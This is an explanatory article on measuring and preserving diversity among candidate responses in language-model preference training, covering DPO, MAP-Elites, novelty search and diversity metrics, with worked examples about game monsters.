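# Measuring and maintaining diversity among candidate responses in preference training

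## Preference training and quality-diversity search: the background

Preference training teaches a language model through comparisons between responses. A model writes several responses to the same request, a person or another model picks the better ones, and training then makes similar responses more likely. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful tone. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists it as one of three methods that developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. The other two are imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

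Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that searches for solutions by keeping many candidates, varying them at random and retaining those that do well. Most search methods look for a single best solution, but quality-diversity search looks for a collection of good ones that differ in kind. This matters for preference training because a model can only learn from a comparison about differences between the responses being compared. If every candidate is a giant insect, the annotator can pick the best insect but can't show whether they would have preferred a fungus.

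### How a preference dataset comes about

A game designer might ask a language model to invent a monster for an underground game world. If the model answers four times, it might produce a giant blind spider that hunts by vibration, a giant blind centipede that also hunts by vibration, a pale worm that bursts through tunnel walls, and a fungus that repeats the voices of lost miners to lure their rescuers. These four responses are the candidate set.

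The candidates then need preference labels, which can come from a human annotator, a judge (a language model with written grading instructions) or a reward model (a model trained on earlier preferences to score responses). Suppose the annotator prefers the fungus to the spider. The dataset gains one preference pair, consisting of the prompt, the fungus as the chosen response and the spider as the rejected one. Four candidates allow six such pairs. Three of the six include the fungus, and the other three compare one burrowing animal with another. Without the fungus, the dataset could only record which burrowing animals the annotator prefers.

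Developers repeat this over many prompts. According to Lambert, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, while the preference stage of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million pairs.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how researchers build preference data, separates writing candidate responses from evaluating them and from converting the judgements into pairs, rankings or scores. Training uses only sampled responses, so the writing stage limits which behaviours can enter the data, and more careful annotation cannot add a response that no model wrote.

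In what Song calls the offline approach, developers take candidate responses from stronger models or existing collections. This takes little computation, but the model then trains on texts it would rarely have written itself. In the online approach, the model in training writes the candidates, which takes more computation. Some recent datasets fix the contrast between responses in advance. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a related model with 0.6 billion. If the prompt asks for a monster, such a pair probably differs more often in how well the monster is written than in what kind of monster it is, such as a spider or a fungus.

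### From comparisons to a trained policy

To turn choices into numbers, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. In the version that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use, each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and the probability that an annotator prefers response *y*₁ to response *y*₂ is

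$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the fungus has a reward of 2.0 and the spider 1.0, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73, so about 73 annotators in 100 would choose the fungus. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change this probability. We can therefore use a preference dataset to compare the monsters, but not to determine whether any of them is good in absolute terms.

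The hidden rewards are unknown, so developers fit a reward model to the pairs. They usually take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it to minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *y*_w is the chosen response and *y*_l the rejected one. The loss shrinks as the chosen response scores further above the rejected one.

The language model in training is called the policy, written π, and for this purpose it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Its parameters are θ. Training looks for the policy that maximises

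$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy writes to prompts from the dataset 𝒟. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before the current round of training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

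$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy puts probability where the reference policy puts little. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this difference, so a large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a small β lets it move further to increase reward.

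Rafailov and colleagues credited this penalty with preserving diversity and preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers, but a small calculation gives some reason for caution. Suppose the reference policy writes about an animal 90% of the time and a fungus 10% of the time, and treat each kind as one response. A new policy that splits its answers evenly has a KL divergence of 0.51 from the reference, while one that writes only about animals has a divergence of 0.11. The penalty for abandoning the rare kind is therefore about a fifth of the penalty for giving it equal room. The penalty protects what the reference policy already does often, and how far that protection goes depends on the optimum of the whole objective.

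Developers first pursued this objective with reinforcement learning: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter route, direct preference optimization (DPO). They showed that the reward of a response can be written as β log(π/π_ref), where π is the policy that maximises the objective, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. That leaves a loss with no separate reward model in it. Let *q*(*y*) be the probability of a response under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The loss for one preference pair is then

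$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log q(y_w) - \log q(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the fungus and halved that of the spider has a loss of 0.63 on this pair. Every training step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, with more weight on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. In the original experiments, a version without that weighting could make the model degenerate.

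The loss for a pair includes only two responses, but the probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so the others change too. According to Lambert, DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more, and the lost probability may go to texts that appear nowhere in the data. It is not well understood how much this matters in practice, but a response missing from the candidate set can still become more or less likely during training, even though no one has judged it.

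A round is one cycle of sampling candidates, labelling them and training on the labels. DPO in its original form takes a single round, with candidates from the reference policy. Many developers run more rounds, using the policy from each one to generate candidates for the next. Lambert counts five documented rounds for Meta's Llama 2 and says that leading models by 2026 go through many, although some newer recipes train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one. Online variants of DPO generate new responses during training. Later candidates therefore depend on the effects of earlier training. If the first round leaves a policy that almost never writes a fungus, annotators in the second round will rarely have the chance to choose one.

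### Novelty search

Researchers in evolutionary computation ran into a similar difficulty well before chatbots existed. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, measures the fitness of each (how well it performs), and makes new candidates by mutation, a random change to an existing one. Fitter candidates produce more offspring. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that such algorithms tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions, even with added measures to encourage diversity. This is usually called premature convergence.

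One cause is that improvement sometimes has to pass through something worse. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when the victim pulls and comes loose only after the victim pushes the fingers together. A search that accepts only immediate progress never finds the push. Their remedy was radical. Novelty search ignores fitness and selects candidates for behaving unlike earlier ones. It keeps an archive of past candidates that were novel when they appeared, and it scores a new candidate *x* by its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours μ₁ to μ_k in the archive and the current population:

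$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. They evolved neural networks to steer the robot and described its behaviour by its final position. On the harder of two mazes, search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and novelty search in 39.

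Another result in the same paper matters more for text. When the researchers removed two of the outer walls, so that the robot could wander into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and fitness-based search in 2. The robot could now keep reaching new places without learning anything about the maze. The space of possible responses to a prompt seems much more like this open maze, because a model can invent strange monsters endlessly and most of them will be no use to a game designer.

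Novelty search also depended on how behaviour was described, and losing detail did much less harm than grouping unlike behaviours together. With a coarse grid of only sixteen end positions, it still solved the enclosed maze, though it needed about three times as many trials. When the researchers described each robot by its fitness alone, which grouped distant places that were equally far from the goal, the success rate fell to 11 in 40.

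### MAP-Elites on a grid of four cells

Quality-diversity search selects for fitness again, but only among similar candidates. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) defines the goal as a maximally diverse collection in which each member performs as well as possible. The best-known such algorithm is MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), which Mouret and Clune present as a short loop that is easy to apply to the monsters.

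The user first chooses a behaviour descriptor, the set of measured features that determine whether two solutions count as different in kind. For the monsters, one feature could be the body (animal or not) and the other the method of attack (force or trickery). Two features with two values each give a grid of four cells, called the archive. Each cell holds at most one response, the best found so far.

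The algorithm starts with a few random solutions. Suppose these are the blind spider, with a reward of 1.0, and the blind centipede, with 1.2. Both are animals that attack by force, so they belong in the same cell, and the centipede takes it. From then on the loop repeats these steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its occupant. In Mouret and Clune's experiments this was a random mutation or a mixture of two parents. For text, a language model can rewrite the occupant.
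2. Measure the descriptor of the new response, which tells the algorithm the cell, and measure its reward.
3. If the cell is empty, put the response there. If the cell has an incumbent, replace it only if the new response scores higher.

Say the first rewrite turns the centipede into one that imitates dripping water to attract thirsty travellers, and that this version scores only 0.7. It is an animal that uses trickery, that cell is empty, and so it goes in. A later rewrite of this second centipede keeps the imitation of sounds and drops the legs, which yields the fungus with the miners' voices, at 2.0. Another rewrite produces a humming fungus at 1.6. It lands in the same cell as the first fungus, loses to the incumbent and disappears. The archive now looks like this:

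| | Attacks by force | Attacks by trickery |
|---|---|---|
| **Animal** | Blind centipede, 1.2 | Dripping-water centipede, 0.7 |
| **Not an animal** | (empty) | Fungus with miners' voices, 2.0 |

Coverage is the share of cells that are filled, and it depends on what counts as filling. Three of the four cells hold some response, but only two hold a response with a reward of at least 1. A measure that combines both concerns is the sum of the best rewards over all cells, which Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, write as

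$$J^* = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \max_{x:\, M(x) \in C_i} J(x)$$

where *J*(*x*) is the quality of a solution, *M*(*x*) its descriptor, and *C*₁ to *C*_s are the cells. *J*\* is the total that a perfect search would reach. The archive above has reached 3.9, if the empty cell counts as zero. A cell may stay empty because nothing could belong there or because the search failed to find what does. A living rockslide would fit the empty cell here, so the search is at fault.

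A search that kept only the highest scorer would have discarded the dripping-water centipede and so lost the fungus descended from it. That example was constructed to turn out this way, but Mouret and Clune saw something similar when they evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. They traced the ancestry of four of the best networks and found that it often passed through many different regions of the grid. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, and its best network also performed better. The paper was a preliminary draft, and pursuing fitness directly tends to work poorly on this task, so the advantage may not be as large on easier problems.

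### From evolution to preference data

Ding and colleagues connect the two fields directly. They compare the premature convergence of an optimiser with mode collapse in a trained model, where the model produces only a limited set of responses. A mode here is a group of responses that give essentially the same answer, so the blind spider and the blind centipede arguably belong to one. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, extend the borrowing to training data that language models write, and they find that quality and diversity often trade off there. Most of the vocabulary translates without much trouble:

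| Evolutionary search | Preference training | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Candidate set | The four monsters |
| Fitness | Reward | 2.0 for the fungus |
| Mutation | Rewriting a response | The centipede learns to imitate water |
| Niche or cell | Kind of response | Animals that use trickery |
| Premature convergence | Loss of modes | Only giant crawling animals remain |

The analogy between quality-diversity search and preference training fails once training begins. An archive stores responses, so a fungus monster stays in its cell until a better response of the same kind replaces it, whatever happens in the other cells. Training a policy changes the distribution that produces responses, and every increase in the probability of one kind of monster reduces the probability left for the others. A developer can therefore fill an archive, train on its contents and still end up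 with a policy that produces only fungus monsters.

MAP-Elites and preference training also differ in which responses compete. In MAP-Elites, the fungus never competes with the spider because they occupy different cells. Mouret and Clune relay the argument that it makes little sense to judge butterflies, bacteria and bears by their speed. The Bradley-Terry model, however, puts all responses to a prompt on a single scale. A pair with the fungus as chosen and the spider as rejected trains the policy to write fewer spiders, however good the rejected one was. An archive can supply both responses, but it gives no reason to rank one above the other. The annotator provides that ranking, which makes the different kinds of response compete again.

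Quality-diversity search and preference training also differ in purpose. Pugh and colleagues assume that all parts of the behaviour space matter equally, which suits an engineer who wants a robot to have many ways of walking. A game designer, however, may have no use for one of the four cells, and an annotator who rejects everything in it is giving useful information.

The first step is to decide which differences between responses count and to measure them, with either a grid or a numerical score. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether a new method of generating candidates has made them more varied. The next steps are to generate candidates, select pairs and train the policy. Each further round repeats these steps with the policy that the previous round changed. The reward model needs a separate test, because one that misjudges responses about fungi, for example, will keep the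 wrong responses in the archive and put the wrong labels in the dataset. A varied set of responses may help to expose such mistakes.

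## Deciding what counts as different, and measuring it

In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model trained to follow instructions, to invent a monster for an underground game world. They sampled ten answers, and all ten were translucent child spirits. The names varied a little (Hollow Echo, Hollow Glimmer, Glimmerwraith), and every backstory involved a lost child whose feelings had stayed behind in the caves. These answers count as different if compared by wording, but not if compared by kind of monster.

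A developer has to choose a behaviour descriptor before measuring diversity. For text, the obvious options are a response's wording, meaning, type of answer, values and problem-solving strategy. Two responses can easily match on one of these and differ on another. For example, two advisers can recommend the same job but express different values, because one recommends it for the salary and the other for the free time.

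Which option fits depends on the task. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sorted requests into eight categories and gave each its own definition of a meaningful difference. Six of them look like this:

| Request | What makes a second response different |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing, since all answers should agree |
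| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Another correct answer |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | Another solution strategy |
| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
| Tell me a riddle. | Other creative elements, such as theme or genre |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view |

### Where a descriptor comes from

The simplest descriptor is a list of features that a developer writes down, such as the body and the method of attack in the monster grid. Anyone can read the list and object to it, but the developer has to think of the features in advance, and a ghost fits badly into a grid made for animals and fungi. Computer programs can be compared more rigorously than monsters because they can be run. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) ran programs on the same test inputs and treated two of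 them as equivalent if all their outputs matched.

Embeddings can measure difference without the list. An embedding is a series of numbers that a model computes from a text, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The usual distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 when both point the same way. This is easy to apply to thousands of prompts, but the choice of embedding model determines what counts as similar, and the criteria are never stated. *emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a software package for such measurements, compares human essays with essays that language models wrote on the same prompts. With an embedding for meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With an embedding for style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models, a difference that measuring only meaning would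 have missed.

Embedding measures and category measures can also give different sizes for the same gap in diversity. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), human ideas were more varied than GPT-4o's by both methods, but the standardised gap was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large with an embedding measure as with measures that sort ideas into categories. The two methods measure different things, so there is little reason to treat either result as the true gap.

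A third source is a judge model, which a developer can instruct in plain words. In *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), GPT-5.4 read 32 solutions to a mathematics problem and rated their variety from 0 to 10 in reasoning flow, formulas and overall approach. The average of these ratings doesn't show how many different strategies the solutions used.

Jain and colleagues compared automatic measures with the majority vote of eleven annotators, who marked 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as the same or different based on whether a user would find the difference meaningful. Three judge models that were told which difference mattered for each task had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for a measure of vocabulary.

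I would not rely too heavily on that lead, because two of the three methods for producing the pairs asked GPT-4o for the kind of difference that the judges then looked for, and each category had only 15 pairs. In creative writing, embedding distance (0.79) did better than two of the three judges (0.74 and 0.67), and the annotators agreed least with one another. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) similarly reports that people agreed less about diversity, which included genre, tone and style, than about quality. The judge model in that study matched the human consensus on diversity slightly better than individual people matched each other, partly because a consensus is less noisy than one person's judgment.

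### Learning the descriptor from people

Developers can also learn the descriptor from human judgements, much as they learn a reward model. This is the idea of Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF), the method of Ding and colleagues. An annotator sees three solutions and picks which of two is more like the third. The method turns each solution into numerical features and projects these onto a map with only a few coordinates. It then adjusts the projection to reduce the loss

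$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big)$$

where *z*₁ is the position of the reference solution on the map, *z*₂ that of the solution the annotator found more similar, and *z*₃ that of the other one. *D* is a distance and *m* a chosen margin.

Suppose the reference is the blind spider and the annotator picks the centipede over the fungus as more similar to it. If the map places the centipede 0.6 from the spider and the fungus 0.5 away, a margin of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.2. Training then moves the centipede closer to the spider and the fungus further away, until the fungus is at least 0.1 further from the spider than the centipede is. The map's coordinates become the axes of the archive. Early solutions tend to be poor and unrepresentative, so the method keeps collecting judgements on newer solutions, updating the map and sorting the solutions again.

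On a simulated robot arm, the natural descriptor is the position of the arm's end. Search with the learned descriptor reached a total quality of 72.5 on a normalised scale, compared with 74.8 for search with the true positions. The best method that learned a descriptor without feedback reached 53.0, and a version of QDHF that learned its descriptor only once, at the start, reached 54.5. The repeated updates therefore seem to have mattered a great deal.

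Those numbers include every solution the search found. A learned map can guide a search well but still organize the solutions poorly. If we count only the solutions in the final archive, QDHF drops to 56.4 on the arm task, while the true descriptor stays at 74.8. In a maze task, the final archive scored 22.5, no better than the 22.9 of a method that uses no feedback.

The evidence also comes from tasks unlike preference data collection. In both robot tasks, a program answered the similarity questions using the true positions, so its answers were perfectly consistent. For image generation, a model trained on human similarity judgements answered them. People then preferred the QDHF images in 58% of comparisons and the baseline's in 32%. Ding and colleagues did not include a text task. Similarity may well be harder to judge between two stories than between two pictures, since one annotator could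 go by plot and another by tone.

### Ten monsters, measured several ways

Once we have a descriptor, we need a number to measure diversity. Suppose a model answers the monster prompt ten times, and six of the monsters are blind spiders, two are fungi with miners' voices, one is a ghost and one is a living rockslide. The answers then form four modes, of sizes 6, 2, 1 and 1.

**Distinct n-grams.** An n-gram is a run of *n* words. The measure is

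$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, can rise even when responses become more alike in meaning. The sentences "A blind spider hunts by vibration" and "A blind fungus hunts by imitation" contain twelve words, eight of them different, so they score 0.67. If the second sentence is replaced with "One sightless arachnid tracks prey through tremors", no word repeats and the score rises to 1, although both sentences now describe the same monster. The ratio also tends to fall with length, because longer texts repeat more words, so researchers often use a corrected version.

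**Mean embedding distance.** For *k* responses with distances *d*_ij between them, this is the average over all pairs:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

For simplicity, this example uses a distance of 0 between two responses in the same mode and 1 between two in different modes. Ten responses make 45 pairs. Sixteen of these pairs lie within a mode (fifteen among the spiders and one among the fungi) and the other 29 span two modes, so the mean distance is 29/45, or about 0.64.

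*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) faults the mean distance for levelling off as variety grows. Ten responses have a mean distance of 0.89 in five equal modes and 1.00 in ten modes, so doubling the number of modes raises the score by only an eighth. The mean distance also favours extremes. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) places 16 points in a square. Their mean distance is 0.91 with four points on each corner, but only 0.71 when they are spread evenly over the square.

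*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding measures on collections of 10,000 items. The researchers varied one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how far apart the categories were. On Wikipedia sentences, mean distance ranked the collections about half as well as it had on simulated data, and the researchers advise against it. Graph Entropy, which they compute from a network linking the texts, did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The Vendi score, described below, reached 0.77.

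This is good evidence against using mean distance, which is still common. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, uses it on dialogue prompts. But the results for mean distance changed with the embedding model, and a candidate set has perhaps 4 to 32 responses, so a ranking from 10,000 sentences may not carry over unchanged.

**Marginal diversity.** This is the distance from one response to its nearest neighbour in the candidate set:

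$$D(r_i) = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where *e*_i is the embedding of response *r*_i. Samuel and colleagues use it to decide which response in a pair to prefer. In the example, the ghost and the rockslide have a marginal diversity of 1 and everything else has 0. The two fungi get 0 because each has a twin, although fungi are much rarer here than spiders.

The average over the set, here 0.2, is one of the measures Su and colleagues recommend for detecting the number of categories. When sets contain duplicates, it can be higher for a less varied set than for a more varied one. Nine identical spiders and one ghost average 0.1, while five different monsters that each appear twice average 0.

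**Distinct-k.** Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count modes directly. Their benchmark has 1,100 prompts that invite varied answers, 100 of them written by the researchers and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two responses belong to the same class if a user who has seen one would gain nothing much from the other, so a story with new character names and the same plot does not count as new. With *c*_i as the class of response *i*,

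$$\text{distinct}_k = |\{c_1, \dots, c_k\}|$$

which is 4 for the ten monsters.

The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to recognise equivalent responses. They then compared each new response with a random member of each existing class and put it in the first class that matched, or started a new one. The number of classes therefore depends somewhat on the order of the responses and on which members are drawn for comparison. It also depends on the classifier, whose reported accuracy is 79% in the paper's main text and 71% in an appendix. In the comparison by Jain and colleagues, the classifier's correlation with human annotators was 0.60, lower than that of plain embedding distance.

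A companion measure, utility, adds quality. It imagines a user who asks for another response with probability *p* each time and gets value only from new classes:

$$U_k = \frac{n_1 u_1 + p\, n_2 u_2 + p^2 n_3 u_3 + \dots + p^{k-1} n_k u_k}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

Here *u*_i is the quality of response *i* on a scale from 1 to 10, and *n*_i is 1 if its class is new and 0 otherwise. With *p* at 0.8, the setting in the paper, a response from a new class counts about six times as much on the second draw as on the tenth. Among the 20 models tested, Llama 3.2-1B, the smallest, gave the highest number of distinct answers, 6.7 out of 10 compared with 3.2 for Llama 3.1-405B. But its utility was lower, at 2.8 compared with 3.4.

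**Effective numbers.** A count of four modes hides the fact that most of the monsters are spiders. Ecologists have a family of measures for this, the Hill numbers. If *p*_m is the share of responses in mode *m*, the Hill number of order *q* is

$$N_q = \Big(\sum_m p_m^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

and a larger *q* gives more weight to the common modes. At *q* = 0 it is the plain count, 4. As *q* approaches 1 it becomes the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ *p*_m log *p*_m), which is 2.97 for shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. At *q* = 2 it is the inverse Simpson index, 1/Σ *p*_m², or 1/0.42 = 2.38. We can read the last figure as saying that two random draws from this distribution coincide as often as they would with 2.38 equally common monsters. All three numbers are correct descriptions of the same ten responses.

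**The Vendi score.** Hill numbers treat a fungus and a ghost as wholly different, even if both lure victims with voices. Friedman and Dieng replace the hard categories with a matrix *K* of similarities between the *k* responses, with 1 on the diagonal. If λ₁ to λ_k are the eigenvalues of *K*/*k*, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

When responses within a mode are identical and responses in different modes have nothing in common, the non-zero eigenvalues are each mode's share of the responses, and the score is again 2.97. If we rate the fungus and the ghost as half alike, the score falls to 2.87. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers, so a developer can choose how much weight to give rare modes here too.

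The score does not measure quality, and Friedman and Dieng say that it needs a separate quality measure. It can also fall when items become more different. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an example with three points on a circle in which moving one point away from both others lowers the score from 1.94 to 1.92. This happens because cosine similarity is negative for two points more than a right angle apart, and the formula treats a strongly negative value much like a strongly positive one. Such pairs are probably rare among answers to the same prompt. Mironov and Prokhorenkova also list three properties that a diversity measure should have: it should rise whenever any distance grows, a duplicate should add less than any new item would, and small changes should have small effects. None of the existing measures they examined has all three. They constructed two that do, but both take too long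 to compute.

**Coverage** and **QD-score** are computed on a grid. Suppose the grid sorts monsters by three kinds of body (animal, fungus or plant, anything else) and two methods of attack (force, trickery), which makes six cells. The four kinds of monster fall into four different cells, and the best responses of each kind have qualities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. Coverage is the fraction of cells that contain a response, here 4/6, or 3/6 if we count only responses with a quality above 0.5. The QD-score adds up the best quality in each cell, which gives 2.8.

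An archive with a quality of 0.47 in all six cells would also have a QD-score of 2.8, even if no monster in it were above the threshold. Neither measure changes if five of the six spiders are removed, as long as the best one remains. Both measures also depend on the grid, since with sixty cells instead of six, ten responses could cover at most a sixth of it.

| Measure | The ten monsters | What it misses |
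|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.64 | Flattens out as modes multiply |
| Average marginal diversity | 0.2 | Any mode whose members all have a twin |
| Distinct-k | 4 | How uneven the modes are |
| Exponential of the entropy | 2.97 | Similarity between modes |
| Inverse Simpson index | 2.38 | Most of the effect of rare modes |
| Coverage, any response | 4/6 | Quality |
| Coverage, quality above 0.5 | 3/6 | Repetition within a cell |
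| QD-score | 2.8 | Whether any single response is good |

These figures describe a sample, which may miss some of the policy's modes. If the policy's true probabilities for the four monsters were 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, ten draws would include 3.2 different monsters on average, and four draws only 2.3. Ten draws would have a 35% chance of containing no ghost. Measuring mode coverage, the number of good modes that a policy produces with non-negligible probability, therefore takes more draws than a typical candidate set provides, and counts from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

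### Diversity among responses that are good enough

A model can easily give diverse answers by giving bad ones. On the NoveltyBench prompts, Samuel and colleagues counted 8.8 distinct answers out of 10 from the base version of Qwen3-4B, which had only learned to predict text, and 2.6 from the version trained to follow instructions. But on a separate test with checkable instructions, the base version succeeded on 35% of prompts and the instruction-trained version on 82%.

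Shypula and colleagues therefore measure effective semantic diversity, which counts only outputs that pass a quality threshold. In its simplest form,

$$\frac{\text{number of different meanings among valid outputs}}{\text{number of all outputs}}$$

If the rockslide fails the threshold and the other nine monsters pass, the ten responses have an effective diversity of 3/10.

They compared base models, models trained by imitation of worked examples, and models trained further on preferences. There were 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task from each model, and 100 creative writing prompts. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. For stories, a judge model rated both quality and similarity, and the researchers multiplied the two stories' quality by their dissimilarity. The table gives the change from imitation-trained to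 preference-tuned models as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation:

| What varies | Code | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Wording | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| Syntax | −1.30 | not applicable |
| Similarity-based diversity, quality ignored | −1.86 | −2.39 |

Measuring only wording would suggest that preference tuning makes code more uniform and stories more varied, but the similarity scores show a loss of variety in both. An earlier workshop version by Shypula and colleagues concluded that preference tuning reduces variety in syntax but preserves it in meaning. The later results fit this pattern less well, since in the stories the wording became more varied while the judge found the ideas more alike.

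Effective diversity rose mainly because more outputs were usable. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than imitation-trained ones (*d* = −1.31). For example, suppose one model writes ten monsters, of which four are usable and all different, while another writes ten usable monsters in five pairs of near-duplicates. The second has higher effective diversity, 0.5 against 0.4. But if we draw four of its usable monsters at random, we get only 3.3 kinds on average, compared with 4 from the first model. The second model is better for a game designer with ten tries, but the first may be better for a developer who can generate thousands of candidates and discard the failures.

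The main analysis of code used a version of the measure that compares pairs of programs and gives a distance of 1 to any pair in which one works and the other fails. A model that wrote the same working program five times and five programs that crashed would score 25/45, or 0.56, while ten working copies of that program would score 0. The simple ratio above gives 0.1 in both cases. This is a good reason to report the share of valid outputs separately.

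### How much diversity is right

None of these measures has a natural target. One NoveltyBench prompt asks for a roll of a make-believe 20-sided die. A fair die would show about eight different numbers in ten rolls, so a model that always produced ten different numbers would be too varied. For other prompts, the target is a matter of opinion. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times, while eight of the researchers each named a different car. Zhang and colleagues point out that any one of those people would probably repeat their answer if asked again. The benchmark doesn't settle whether a model should resemble one consistent person or a whole population.

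Where there is a population to compare with, we can at least measure the gap. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the collision probability *C*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. It equals Σ *p*_m², so it is the inverse Simpson index turned upside down. Their collision ratio is

$$R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{target})}$$

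A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the target. A higher ratio means it repeats itself too much, and a lower one means it varies too much. If game designers collectively invented four kinds of monster in the proportions 6, 2, 1 and 1, the target's collision probability would be 0.42. A model that wrote nine spiders for every fungus would have a collision probability of 0.82 and a ratio of 1.95, which means about half as many effective choices as the target. A model that wrote ten kinds equally often would have a ratio of 0.24.

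The researchers tested four small open models on three large opinion surveys. They gave each model a demographic group, a question and the possible answers, then compared its answer probabilities with real respondents' answers. Three models were too uniform on every survey, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1. For programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of the models' programs with that of accepted human solutions. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were less varied than people, but both Qwen models were more varied, which doesn't fit the common view that language models are not diverse enough.

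Training on human answers moved the models towards the target, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey had a median ratio within 10% of 1. A little training could move a model further from the target, however. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of no more than 0.1. These results are about imitating human answers, and more preference data may not have the same effect because preference training has a different objective.

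The ratio also has a serious weakness because it doesn't reflect which answers are common. A model that wrote six fungi for every two spiders, with the ghost and the rockslide as before, would have a ratio of exactly 1 and still misrepresent the designers. A developer with a real target should also compare each mode's share.

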